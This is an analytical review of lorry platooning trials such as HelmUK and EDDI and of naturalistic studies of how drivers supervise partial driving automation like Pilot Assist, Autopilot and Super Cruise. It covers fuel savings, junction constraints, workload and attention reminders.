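Arithmetic shows that a human cannot brake in time at very short gaps. In an experiment published in 2017, researchers studied how driving that close feels and how it affects the rest of the driver's work. They tested 24 professional lorry drivers, all men, in the moving simulator of the Swedish Road and Transport Research Institute. Most of the drivers did regional or long-distance work.

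Each participant made three 45-minute drives at about 82 km/h. In the baseline drive, the driver used standard cruise control. With partial automation, the lorry followed 10 metres behind another while the driver steered. With full automation, the lorry also steered itself and the driver had nothing to do. The traffic was light at first, then heavy, then heavy with fog. At that speed, 10 metres is a time gap of 0.44 seconds, much shorter than the gap used by ENSEMBLE's support function.

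Drivers tended to find partial automation the most demanding. On a workload questionnaire, they rated it significantly higher than full automation, but the difference from the baseline narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). A test of how quickly they responded to lights at the edge of their vision showed no effect of automation. The researchers concluded that partial automation increased workload compared with both other conditions, a somewhat stronger claim than these results support.

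With partial automation, drivers made about eight more steering corrections per minute than in the baseline drive, varied more in their lane position, and drove about 10 centimetres further to the right. The researchers suggest that the trailer caused this by blocking the view, because an earlier study found that people steer less accurately when they can see no more than 15 metres ahead. Automating the speed made the driver's remaining task harder, much as Bainbridge predicted for process plants.

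Drivers trusted both kinds of automation less than standard cruise control, and rated both as less useful and less satisfying. Trust did not differ significantly between partial and full automation, so steering for themselves did not make drivers noticeably more comfortable with the short gap.

The researchers also reported that drivers felt more aware of the situation with automation, and suspected that the drivers were overconfident. The reported increase in awareness is doubtful. Drivers rated awareness and trust on scales from the same set, adapted from aviation. Automation scored higher on both, yet the researchers concluded that drivers trusted it less. If both scales run in the same direction, drivers felt less aware with automation.

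Sleepiness increased most clearly with full automation, to 1.4 points above baseline on a nine-point scale. Drivers also became sleepier as traffic grew heavier and fog set in, particularly with automation. Since the fog always came last, this could be an effect of the longer drive. Steering seemed to delay sleepiness rather than prevent it.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of automation from those of looking at a trailer, because the baseline drive had no lorry 10 metres ahead. A fairer comparison would have included a platoon with a longer gap. The researchers also staged no emergencies or system failures, so the drivers never had to brake for themselves. At 10 metres, a driver would have had 0.44 seconds to respond if both lorries could brake equally hard.

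## Platooning trials on public roads

ENSEMBLE's engineers abandoned supervised platooning at a time gap of 0.8 seconds, partly because they expected drivers to react too slowly if the braking failed. A British project called HelmUK used the same gap on open motorways, with a driver steering and supervising in each of three lorries. The *HelmUK final report* (2022), published by National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, says the platoon was safe enough for the trial to finish but saved hardly any fuel. The short time the lorries spent in formation contributed a lot to both results.

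### Making 0.8 seconds acceptable

In the second and third lorries, software controlled the speed and the driver steered. A lane-keeping system corrected the steering only when a lorry was about to cross a line. Drivers had to be ready to take over at any moment, but the designers did not rely on them to make emergency stops. The normal speed control could brake at up to 4 m/s². A separate collision-avoidance system, which combined radio messages with its own radar, could brake at up to 6 m/s². If a fault disabled that system, a backup could brake at up to 4 m/s².

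The formula for lorries with unequal brakes shows roughly how far this protection extended. Suppose the lorry ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from 53 mph and the follower responds after 0.2 seconds. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 16.4 metres and has 19 metres, so it stops in time. With only the backup, it would need nearly 40 metres and would hit the lorry ahead after about 2.9 seconds unless its driver braked harder. The driver therefore remained the fallback only when a very hard stop and a fault happened together.

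The project originally aimed for a gap of 0.5 seconds. DAF, which built the lorries and the platooning system, found in tests that braking varied too much for that. The system also compared the lorries' loads and lengthened the gap when a heavy lorry followed a light one, up to 1.4 seconds for a full lorry behind an empty one. HelmUK avoided these longer gaps by putting the heaviest lorry first. The three lorries carried 22.5 tonnes, 9.2 tonnes and nothing, so the system could hold 0.8 seconds throughout. They were also the same model from the same year, which removed some of the variation in brakes that a haulier with a mixed fleet would face.

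Track tests exposed a weakness that the designers could not fix in time. When a motorcycle moved in between two lorries, the system did not reliably detect it, and sometimes neither widened the gap nor disengaged. The project dealt with this silent failure by making drivers responsible for spotting vehicles that cut in.

A driver has little time to respond when a motorcycle cuts into such a short gap. A motorcycle 2.2 metres long in the middle of a 19-metre space has about 8.4 metres behind it, or 0.35 seconds at 53 mph. A driver who saw the rider coming could open the gap in advance, but one who noticed only when the rider braked would be too late. The reviewers found no dangerous motorcycle cut-in during the road trial, so the trial provides no evidence of how well drivers would cope.

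### A trial in stages

HelmUK's organisers handed over control in stages, including when they moved from the track to the road. They wrote a safety case, which sets out the risks of an activity and why the precautions are thought to be sufficient. Two safety groups reviewed it, and Cranfield University acted as an independent assessor. At the university's suggestion, the project also adopted a policy to protect anyone who reported a safety concern.

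The first phase covered design, driver training and track tests. At Millbrook, a test track whose high-speed circuit is almost a perfect circle, the constant bend caused a radar error and the platooning system would not engage, so the team had to move to another track. In the second phase, after a delay caused by the pandemic, DAF's drivers took the lorries onto the motorway to check that the system worked there. The main data collection ran from September 2021 to January 2022.

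The route followed the M5 and M6 for 109 miles between Avonmouth and Stafford, and the lorries drove it once in each direction on a trial day. In the main phase, platooning days alternated with days when the same lorries followed one another without platooning, usually on ordinary adaptive cruise control with a 1.6-second gap. This is a demanding comparison because the alternative is also modern and already saves some fuel.

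At the end of each day, the safety team decided whether the trial could continue the next morning. Data loggers flagged hard braking, close approaches and activations of the collision-avoidance system. Cameras checked for phone use, smoking and lorries leaving their lane, and drivers could press a button to mark anything they considered unsafe. Analysts watched the video of each flagged event. During the main phase they took an average of one or two events a day to the risk team, and on many days none. Over the whole project they reviewed more than 4,000 events and escalated four for review with the client.

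The team paused the trial early in the second phase, when nobody was sure how automatic braking inside the platoon would affect the traffic behind. It resumed after a review found that the braking had not created an immediate hazard. No safety event stopped the main phase.

### How much platooning the trial contained

The project reported 58 days on the road and more than 12,000 miles, but the lorries were not platooning for much of that distance. The main phase produced 28 days of usable data, and about half of those were comparison days. On the platooning days, the lorries spent 36.8% of their driving time in formation. At that rate, fourteen round trips of 218 miles come to only about 1,100 miles of platooning, plus an unstated amount from the second phase.

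Injury crashes on motorways are far too rare for such a distance to reveal a change in their number. The researchers therefore recorded harsh braking, the time gap and the time to collision as surrogate safety measures, which stand in for crashes.

The platoon did well by these measures. It held its position steadily, and the gap never fell below 0.8 seconds, whereas the lorries occasionally came closer than that on comparison days. The gap result is less reassuring than it seems, because a lorry that holds a gap of exactly 0.8 seconds all morning has half the usual room throughout. The measures show that the speed control worked accurately, but not what would happen if it failed.

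The researchers also used the trial data, crash records and their own expertise to judge how platooning would affect the main kinds of serious lorry crash.

| Type of crash | Share of fatal and serious lorry crashes | Expected effect of platooning |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry hits the rear of another vehicle | 29.8% | Benefit |
| Crash while changing lane | 27.9% | Small harm |
| Another vehicle hits the rear of a lorry | 22.2% | Benefit for the first two lorries |
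| Lorry alone | 5.4% | Little or no overall effect |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist involved | 5.4% | No difference |

National Highways concluded that platooning was at least as safe as adaptive cruise control if somebody managed the risk at junctions. The reasoning behind the table does not fully support such a firm conclusion. Part of the expected benefit comes from lane-keeping assistance, which a haulier could fit without platooning. Another part comes from the last lorry shielding the two in front from traffic behind, but an inattentive driver may hit the last lorry instead.

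### Unwanted braking

The clearest sign of trouble was the behaviour of the collision-avoidance system. In about half of its activations, it worked as intended to prevent a possible collision. The reason for the other activations was less clear, and most of them happened during lane changes. Two involved harsh braking that could have caused a following vehicle to hit the back of a lorry.

Some of this happened because drivers misunderstood how much control they had. They had to leave the platoon before changing lanes, and the dashboard displayed one message while the lorry was disengaging and another when it had finished. Drivers sometimes changed lanes before the process was complete, believing they were fully back in control. The collision-avoidance system was still active, and it sometimes braked unnecessarily.

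The final report gives no count of how often drivers took over because something had gone wrong. Planned takeovers happened regularly, because the drivers dissolved the platoon by hand before most junctions, after agreeing on it over headsets. National Highways describes this as difficult even for well-trained drivers, who had to remember which junctions they could cross in formation. The project team also used a lorry simulator to study how drivers exchange control with the system, but treated the work as preparation for training, and the final report includes no results from it.

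### Workload and attention

After driving, participants rated their workload on a questionnaire covering mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. Platooning raised the average by about 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 100, a statistically significant difference but too small to matter much. Participants gave similar ratings for joining, following and leaving the platoon. Drivers of the last lorry reported the highest workload and drivers of the first the lowest, but some drivers had swapped places more often than others, so this may reflect differences between people.

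In the Swedish simulator, where lorries followed only 10 metres apart, drivers also tended to find platooning more demanding than ordinary driving. HelmUK's gap was almost twice as long, which may explain why the effect there was so slight. Neither result supports the suggestion people in the freight industry made to the project, that time in a following lorry should count only partly towards a driver's legal driving hours.

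The HelmUK trial provides very little evidence on whether attention fades, because the drivers never followed for long. A typical spell in formation lasted two to three minutes, and the longest for a following driver was about eight. In both Mackworth's clock test and the Gothenburg experiment, problems with attention appeared after about half an hour. HelmUK's drivers had to do something every few minutes, which may have kept them alert. If so, drivers in a better platoon that ran for hours would lose that protection.

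The researchers also modelled the view from the cab and found that most drivers inside a platoon would be unable to read the variable speed limits and direction signs at the side of the road. They would have to rely on the first driver to obey the limits. This caused no problems in a trial where everyone knew the route and could talk to each other.

### Why only six junctions were suitable

The platoon travelled in the lane nearest the slip roads, so cars joining the motorway had to get past it or merge into it. A 4.5-metre car in the middle of a 19-metre gap has about 7 metres on either side, compared with nearly 17 metres in the 38-metre gap of adaptive cruise control. A driver who cannot find a space may have to slow down and join fast traffic at low speed, or run past the end of the slip road.

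The team considered opening the gaps slightly at every junction, but judged that this would not remove the danger. It also considered letting the drivers decide as they approached, depending on the traffic, but they had to begin about 500 metres before the junction, when they could not yet reliably see whether anyone would be trying to join.

The lorries' speeds explain this distance. To open the gaps, the second lorry slowed by 5 km/h and the third by 8 km/h. For both gaps to double, the third had to drop back about 38 metres relative to the first. At a difference of 8 km/h, or 2.2 metres per second, this takes 17 seconds, not counting the time needed to slow down, and the platoon covers about 400 metres in those 17 seconds.

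Instead, the team assessed each junction in advance. It calculated how much a joining vehicle might have to slow in the worst case, and required at least 255 metres for merging. Fifteen of the 60 junctions on the round trip passed. The team then checked whether drivers on the slip road had room to accelerate and a clear view, whether the layout was simple, and whether there was a hard shoulder to escape onto. Traffic officers who knew the road also gave their opinions, and six junctions remained after this second review.

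At those six junctions, video, vehicle data and traffic sensors showed no clear effect of platooning on other road users. Two drivers had to brake or accelerate sharply to join or leave the motorway at the junctions the researchers analysed, but a review found no link to the platoon. The lorries were in a platoon of at least two for only about half the time they spent passing the suitable junctions. The result supports the choice of these six junctions, but the danger at the other 54 is unknown because the team never let the platoon cross them.

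Each lorry added to a platoon roughly halves the number of suitable junctions, and only one of the six could have accommodated four lorries. Junctions on the route were about as far apart as on the average English motorway, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to the M5 and M6.

### What each interruption cost

On the M5, the lorries used 0.5% less fuel with platooning than on the comparison days. This was not statistically significant, and the team calculated that it would have needed thousands of journeys to confirm a difference that small.

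The M5 figure is more believable than the larger 1.6% saving on the whole route. On the M6, the lorries apparently saved 4.2%, although they spent only 13.6% of their time in formation. All three lorries saved similar amounts, whereas a real slipstream should help the first one least. Traffic was probably worse on the comparison days, which made platooning look better than it was.

| | Time in formation or closing up | First lorry | Second lorry | Third lorry | All three |
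|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 as driven | 53.5% | −0.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| M5 without the unsuitable junctions | 74.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Parts of the route with the most platooning | 85.7% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Uninterrupted platooning | 100% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 4.1% |

The researchers calculated the lower three rows from selected parts of the data. When they also adjusted for traffic, weather and other influences, the savings in the two middle rows rose to 2.5% and 2.6%. The project usually gives the 53.5% in the first row as the time spent in a platoon, but that includes 6.8% spent closing up. The lorries held formation on the M5 for 46.7% of the time.

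Junctions reduced the fuel saving because the lorries spent less time in formation, and the second and third lorries burned extra fuel to catch up each time the platoon re-formed. After closing up, the platoon had to stay together for about 100 to 120 seconds, or 1.5 to 1.8 miles, to recover that fuel. Most spells in formation lasted less than two minutes, so many of them probably saved nothing.

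A rough calculation shows how these figures fit together:

**net saving = share of time in formation × uninterrupted saving × (1 − break-even time ÷ length of spell)**

The lorries spent 46.7% of the time in formation, and the uninterrupted saving was 4.1%. With spells of 150 seconds and a break-even time of 110 seconds, only about 0.27 of each spell produced a net saving, so the estimated overall saving is 0.467 × 4.1% × 0.27, or about 0.5%. The close match with the measured figure is partly luck, because the spells varied in length. If re-forming had used no extra fuel, the same lorries would have saved about 1.9%, so on this estimate the repeated catching up used nearly three-quarters of the fuel that the slipstream saved. Spells of ten minutes would have raised the net saving to about 1.6%.

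The precaution that protected joining traffic therefore removed most of the trial's economic purpose. Platooning at night might solve this problem, because fewer vehicles join the motorway then and a platoon might safely cross more junctions. Hauliers who spoke to the project team considered night journeys between depots the most promising use, but HelmUK did not test them.

### Longer runs in Germany

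Following drivers did a more realistic amount of platooning in EDDI, a German project that Schmeitz (2022) summarises for ENSEMBLE in *Truck platooning projects, programs and cooperation groups*. For seven months from June 2018, professional drivers took two electronically linked MAN lorries along the A9 motorway between the Nuremberg and Munich branches of the haulier DB Schenker, covering about 35,000 kilometres. The lorries drove 15 to 21 metres apart, or about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h.

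EDDI also found a larger fuel saving than HelmUK. According to National Highways, EDDI's first lorry saved 1.3% and its second 3% to 4%. The German lorries had fewer interruptions because they drove at night and separated before motorway intersections but not before most other junctions. The two savings may also have different baselines, because several earlier projects compared a platoon with a lorry driving alone. In HelmUK's tests, in good conditions and without interruptions, three lorries on ordinary adaptive cruise control used 2.9% less fuel than lorries driving alone.

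The platooning system worked smoothly 98% of the time, and the driver of the second lorry had to intervene only once every 2,000 kilometres, or about 17 times in the whole trial. At 80 km/h, a driver would supervise for about 25 hours, or several working days, between interventions.

Schmeitz presents this as evidence of reliability, which it is, but these are also the conditions in which Bainbridge and Endsley expected supervision to weaken. A count of interventions includes only the problems drivers responded to, so it cannot show what share they missed. Even if drivers had handled all 17 problems perfectly, the trial would be too small to show that supervision was dependable, because a supervisor who misses 16% of failures would still handle 17 in a row about one time in 20.

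The drivers praised the comfort of platooning and felt generally safe. Sarah-Maria Castritius and colleagues examined such attitudes in *Acceptance of Truck Platooning by Professional Drivers on German Highways* (2020). Acceptance matters to hauliers because they cannot use a system that drivers refuse to switch on. Acceptance is much less useful as a measure of safety, since all the drivers who crashed at Gothenburg had trusted the automation to deal with the object.

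### Seven makes and other roads

HelmUK and EDDI each used lorries from a single manufacturer, but lorries that meet by chance on a motorway will usually be of different makes. Schmeitz reports that ENSEMBLE, in its final year, drove up to seven lorries of different makes in real traffic, in one or more platoons. The lorries kept a gap of about 1.5 seconds, which gave their drivers more time to react than those in the British and German trials.

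The tests showed that lorries from rival manufacturers could exchange messages and coordinate their speed, but they did not test supervision over months of ordinary work. Drivers in a demonstration have a particular reason to watch the lorry ahead. The longer gap also makes the result hard to compare with HelmUK's.

Researchers have also taken platoons onto other kinds of road. Margrete Eitrheim and colleagues studied drivers' workload on rural roads in Norway, and a Canadian project ran lorries between Calgary and Edmonton. Rural roads have bends, hills and oncoming traffic, which give a following driver more to do than on a straight motorway. Good results on motorways therefore don't necessarily apply to rural roads, and for this reason National Highways recommends keeping platoons to motorways and similar roads for now.

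### What selected drivers can show

HelmUK's main phase was supposed to use ordinary professional drivers from the logistics company DHL. Instead, it used five DAF specialists whose job was working with prototypes. They were meant to train the DHL drivers, and started in June 2021 but never finished.

The training course went unfinished partly because of a national shortage of lorry drivers. The training also caused problems of its own. Some drivers had expected the system to do more of the driving, the lessons and tests put them under more pressure than the organisers had anticipated, and they found it hard to learn the rules for talking over the headsets. The unfinished course gives a better idea of ordinary use than many of the trial's successful days, because professional lorry drivers misunderstood what the system would do even with somebody there to explain it.

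The specialists' results are still useful for judging the machinery, because radio messages, brakes and speed control should work much the same whoever is in the cab. The results for workload, trust and takeovers are harder to apply to other drivers. A test driver expects a prototype to fail and knows what failure looks like. A camera also monitors the test driver for fatigue, and a team reviews the day's events each evening. An ordinary driver would have no daily review and might have a delivery to make on time.

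National Highways argues that a commercial system should need little formal training, because the cost of an extensive course would ruin an already weak business case. But the trial relied on training for some of its most important precautions. Drivers had to notice motorcycles, remember the junctions and know when the lorry had really left the platoon. The project proposes automating the junction task and improving motorcycle detection. Until manufacturers do both, the trial's safety record does not apply to a system sold with a short briefing.

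Trials could come closer to ordinary use by lending lorries to haulage drivers for months, as researchers in Utah lent cars to commuters. They would need to record missed problems as well as interventions, and include stretches long enough for drivers to become bored. Tests of silent failures would have to stay on a track or in a simulator, because it would be unethical to make a lorry's brakes fail on a public road, 19 metres behind another lorry, to test whether the driver notices.

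### Why companies lost interest

Hauliers told HelmUK they would generally want a fuel saving of at least 5% before investing. Only 14%, mostly the larger companies, would consider a saving of 2% to 5%. Even uninterrupted platooning with a 0.8-second gap between trucks saved less than 5%.

The project estimated the initial cost of equipment and training at about £3,000 per lorry, or £9,000 for a platoon of three. With a fuel saving of 2.6% and half of all trips in a platoon, the three lorries would save about £8,550 over ten years, which is less than the initial cost. The most favourable case assumed a fuel saving of 4.1%, dedicated lanes and platooning on about 90% of trips. The lorries would then save about £37,200 over ten years and take more than two years to repay the initial cost. These figures exclude the cost of lorries waiting for each other.

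The savings are also uneven. On the M5 the first lorry used slightly more fuel than usual, so a haulier would have no reason to lead a competitor's lorries without payment. The project team considered a service that would match lorries and share the savings, but thought it too complicated for such small sums.

Daimler Trucks had already reached a similar conclusion in the United States. In January 2019, it announced that platooning had saved less fuel than expected even in perfect conditions, and that the saving shrank whenever lorries separated and had to accelerate to reconnect. The company saw no business case for platooning new, aerodynamic lorries on long-distance American routes. It turned instead to lorries that could drive themselves at Level 4.

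HelmUK independently measured the same effect on a different continent, with another manufacturer's lorries. This makes Daimler's explanation more convincing than a company's account of its own change of plan usually is. Poor driver supervision is not part of either explanation. Companies lost interest before anyone had done enough platooning to find out whether drivers could supervise safely over a period of years.

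The safety technology may remain in use even if trucks stop driving in close formation. TRL's *HelmUK* (2022), a summary by the research company that led the trial, strongly recommends using it at more typical gaps. Radio-linked braking would give drivers earlier help without the trucks blocking slip roads. This is much like ENSEMBLE's support function and has the same commercial weakness. Hauliers would be paying for safety and convenience, and HelmUK did not establish how much they would be willing to pay for them.

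### Removing the following driver

ENSEMBLE's autonomous function was attractive because it would save wages, but that requires removing the supervisor whom the British and German trials kept in the cab. In 2021, a Japanese government project drove three lorries along part of the Shin-Tomei Expressway with nobody in the driver's seat of the second and third. They travelled at about 80 km/h and about 9 metres, or 0.4 seconds, apart, which would have been too close for a human to take over in time.

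Companies have found it hard to turn such demonstrations into a business. Peloton Technology, a Californian company that had developed platooning with a driver in each lorry, announced in 2019 that it would work on a version with a driver only in the first. It closed in 2021. Locomation, in Pittsburgh, planned to let the second driver rest while that driver's lorry followed the first by itself, and closed in 2023.

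In 2025, Ohio and Indiana began a more cautious project on Interstate 70, in which a lorry can automatically follow and steer behind the one ahead, but each still has a professional driver. Keeping both drivers gives up the saving in wages until the technology is proven, and it brings back the problem of keeping the following driver attentive.

ENSEMBLE's specification shows that a driverless lorry following a human-driven one still needs most of the abilities of a lorry that drives alone. Once engineers have built a lorry with those abilities, a haulier may prefer to send it out alone rather than wait for a lead lorry.

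## Recordings of drivers using partial automation

The platooning trials relied mostly on selected drivers, and HelmUK's drivers spent only minutes at a time in formation. Cars with partial automation are already on sale, so researchers can watch ordinary people supervise it for weeks. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers install cameras and a data logger in a car, lend it to a volunteer for about a month and ask them to drive as usual, with no experimenter on board. The logger records speed, position and whether the automation is on. Annotators then mark from the video where the driver is looking, where their hands are and what else they are doing.

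Drivers might behave better when they are on camera, but *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which drivers seemed to get used to the cameras in less than an hour.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied Boston-area commuters who borrowed a Volvo S90. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, adds lane centring to adaptive cruise control. Volvo expects the driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel.

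In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported on ten of these drivers. They counted drivers as disengaged when handling electronics, such as a phone, or when both hands were off the wheel, so a driver gazing out of the side window with one hand on the wheel still counted as engaged. The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as when driving by hand, or less often.

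IIHS later found errors in the video coding and had all the Volvo footage coded again. According to the correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. That seems to be a mix-up, because *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the same ten drivers again along with 19 others, gives a ratio of 17 only for the comparison with manual driving. Compared with the first two weeks, the odds rose about 9.5 times. These drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two.

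The 29 drivers fall into three groups because Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study. After the first update, the car kept steering in more places, such as through curves. The second update made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent on visual-manual distractions, which here include eating, grooming and reaching for objects as well as using electronics.

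| | First two weeks | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, driving by hand | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B, driving by hand | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, driving by hand | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Group C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The apparent growth in complacency in groups A and B is based on very little driving. Both groups were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and less careful two weeks later. But in the footage analysed from the last two weeks, the ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about an hour, so the 6.2% of hands-off driving comes to less than four minutes. Group B used it for 0.6 hours. Nearly all of that group's distraction came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, which took up less than nine minutes, and one or two people having breakfast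 could account for most of it. The group's use of electronics with Pilot Assist fell from 6.7% to 1.3%.

Group C provides much more data, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist, and does not fit the pattern of a slow decline. These drivers spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on distractions from the first fortnight onwards. Their odds of distraction in that fortnight were 2.25 times as high as in manual driving. The ratio fell to 1.34 in the second fortnight, partly because the drivers had also become more distracted in manual driving, and this smaller difference was not statistically significant.

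Group C might have differed from the others because they drove more on motorways, because they had the updated software, or because their training stressed the benefits of automation, whereas the earlier training had stressed its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. The distraction measure includes pressing buttons on the steering wheel, so it may count some drivers who were only adjusting the automation. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that plenty of driving on roads where the system works well may speed up the change in behaviour. If so, a month is not a reliable measure of how long good supervision lasts.

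### Learning when the reminder will come

Drivers also adapt to a car's attention reminders. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention mainly by whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel, and it did not use the car's driver-facing camera for monitoring.

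The first reminder was a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, Autopilot added a tone, then more tones. Finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

In 12,161 miles with Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of these reminders at the first, silent stage. Over the month, first-stage reminders became more frequent, while escalated ones became rarer.

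| Reminders per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Mueller and colleagues interpret this as drivers learning how long they could do something else before Autopilot issued a reminder, and how little they had to do to make the reminder stop. When their hands were off the wheel, drivers took about 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder, and this hardly changed over the month. But they let go again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

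Many reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, because the sensor registers force and a resting hand may not apply any. The share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in week 1 to 43% in week 4. Over the same period, drivers let go of the wheel for long spells more often. Applying those shares to the rates in the table shows that reminders with both hands off rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. The falling share therefore cannot be explained only by drivers learning to keep a little pressure on the wheel, which would have eliminated needless reminders without increasing the others.

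The reminders did little to interrupt drivers' other activities. Drivers spent 26% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder on activities unrelated to driving, and 23% of the ten seconds after it. They could clear an Autopilot reminder by nudging the steering wheel or turning a scroll wheel on it, neither of which requires looking up. In 126 cases they nudged the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The reminder also drew their eyes away from the road because it appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it.

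Reminders escalated to a lockout 16 times, and one driver accounted for 12 of these. There were nine lockouts in the first week and only one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that losing access to the system is an effective deterrent. But so few drivers were locked out that the decline mostly reflects one driver's behavior. The video also casts doubt on the idea that lockouts identify the worst offenders. In eight of the nine lockouts where annotators could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder began. Some of these drivers may have thought they were already doing what Autopilot required.

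The annotators examined only the seconds around each reminder, and sunglasses or darkness hid the driver's eyes in about a third of cases. The study therefore gives no overall figure for how much drivers watched the road. It does show that people can comply with a steering-force check without returning their attention to driving.

### When Super Cruise stops steering

Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check which way their head is facing. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 people who each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. The drivers used Super Cruise for 5,514 miles, and it prompted them to take over 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. The reasons included roadworks, sensor failures and drivers accelerating too hard.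 The researchers analysed the 187 cases in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least ten seconds.

Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 78% of the ten seconds before these requests. Those with both hands off when the request came took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise keeps centring the car until the driver steers, so the delay is less dangerous than it would be if the system stopped steering at the request. Even the hands-free drivers took slightly less time than the 2.72-second average in the takeover experiments, as one would expect from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road.

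Their eyes took longer to settle than their hands.

| Share of glances | Five seconds before | Five seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 83% | 68% |
| Instrument cluster | 8% | 27% |

Drivers were probably looking at the instruments to find out what the car was doing and why. They looked back and forth much more often, and their long looks at the road became shorter, falling at the 85th percentile from 6.6 seconds before the request to 1.8 seconds after it. In the journal version of the study, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) estimate that drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to reach a steady level of holding the wheel, but that their attention to the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds.

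A takeover request can therefore make drivers look at the road less just when they need to understand the traffic. A clearer message, placed closer to the driver's line of sight, might help. But in 89% of cases adaptive cruise control stayed on after the automatic steering stopped, so many of these drivers may have had time to read a message safely. The researchers did not examine the traffic around each event, so it is unclear whether drivers would have looked down if a lorry had been braking ahead.

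### City streets

Newer systems also work in towns, where junctions, cyclists and pedestrians leave less time to correct a mistake. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's FSD (Supervised) as a system in which the driver enters a destination and the car handles all the steering, braking, lane changes and junctions on the way. There are still few independent recordings of how well drivers supervise it.

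Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled by far the largest collection of takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars ran software based on openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. In about a third of the clips openpilot was driving, and in the rest it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. Each 20-second clip shows the driving before and after the automation switched off.

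The researchers analysed 6,206 takeovers, on urban as well as faster roads, in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, acting on their own judgement. The researchers also built a model of how people brake after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving just before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the vehicle ahead was looming faster than it would have with the simulated human in control. Drivers seem to step in when the car gets closer to the traffic ahead than they would have allowed.

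The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and in 78.5% of those the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. A closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, so this does not mean that the driver made things worse. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

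The collection is less useful for judging attention because it has no video of the driver's face. Like EDDI's count of interventions, it also leaves out the hazards that drivers missed. The analysis excludes turns and stops at red lights, which are part of what makes city driving difficult. People who install recording software in their own cars are probably more interested in automation than most drivers.

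Tesla has far more data of its own. Its *Article 39*, which supports a request for regulatory exemptions, covers 513 million lane changes that FSD (Supervised) made in North America. The driver monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, or nearly 13 million. Tesla presents this as a sign of high attentiveness, but the figure counts only the inattention that Tesla's own monitor detected and warned about. A low rate could mean that drivers were watching, that the monitor was lenient, or that drivers had learned the timing of its warnings, as they did with the older Autopilot reminders.

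Professional evaluators were less favourable. Cannon (2026), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*, reports on a 1,000-mile test by AMCI Testing, an independent company. AMCI warned that smooth driving leads people to become less alert and miss sudden errors. This is plausible, but AMCI did not measure it.

### Drivers choose the easy roads

In all these studies, drivers chose when to switch the automation on. Russell and colleagues, who lent ten cars of five makes to 120 people around Washington, DC, found that drivers were less likely to use the automation in heavy traffic, in rain and off interstate highways. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison with manual driving misleading.

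An invented example shows how. Suppose a driver spends half the time in light traffic and half in heavy traffic, and handles a phone for 10% of the time in light traffic and 2% in heavy traffic, whether or not the automation is on. The automation is on for 80% of the light-traffic driving and 20% of the heavy. Phone use is then:

**with automation: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%**

**by hand: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%**

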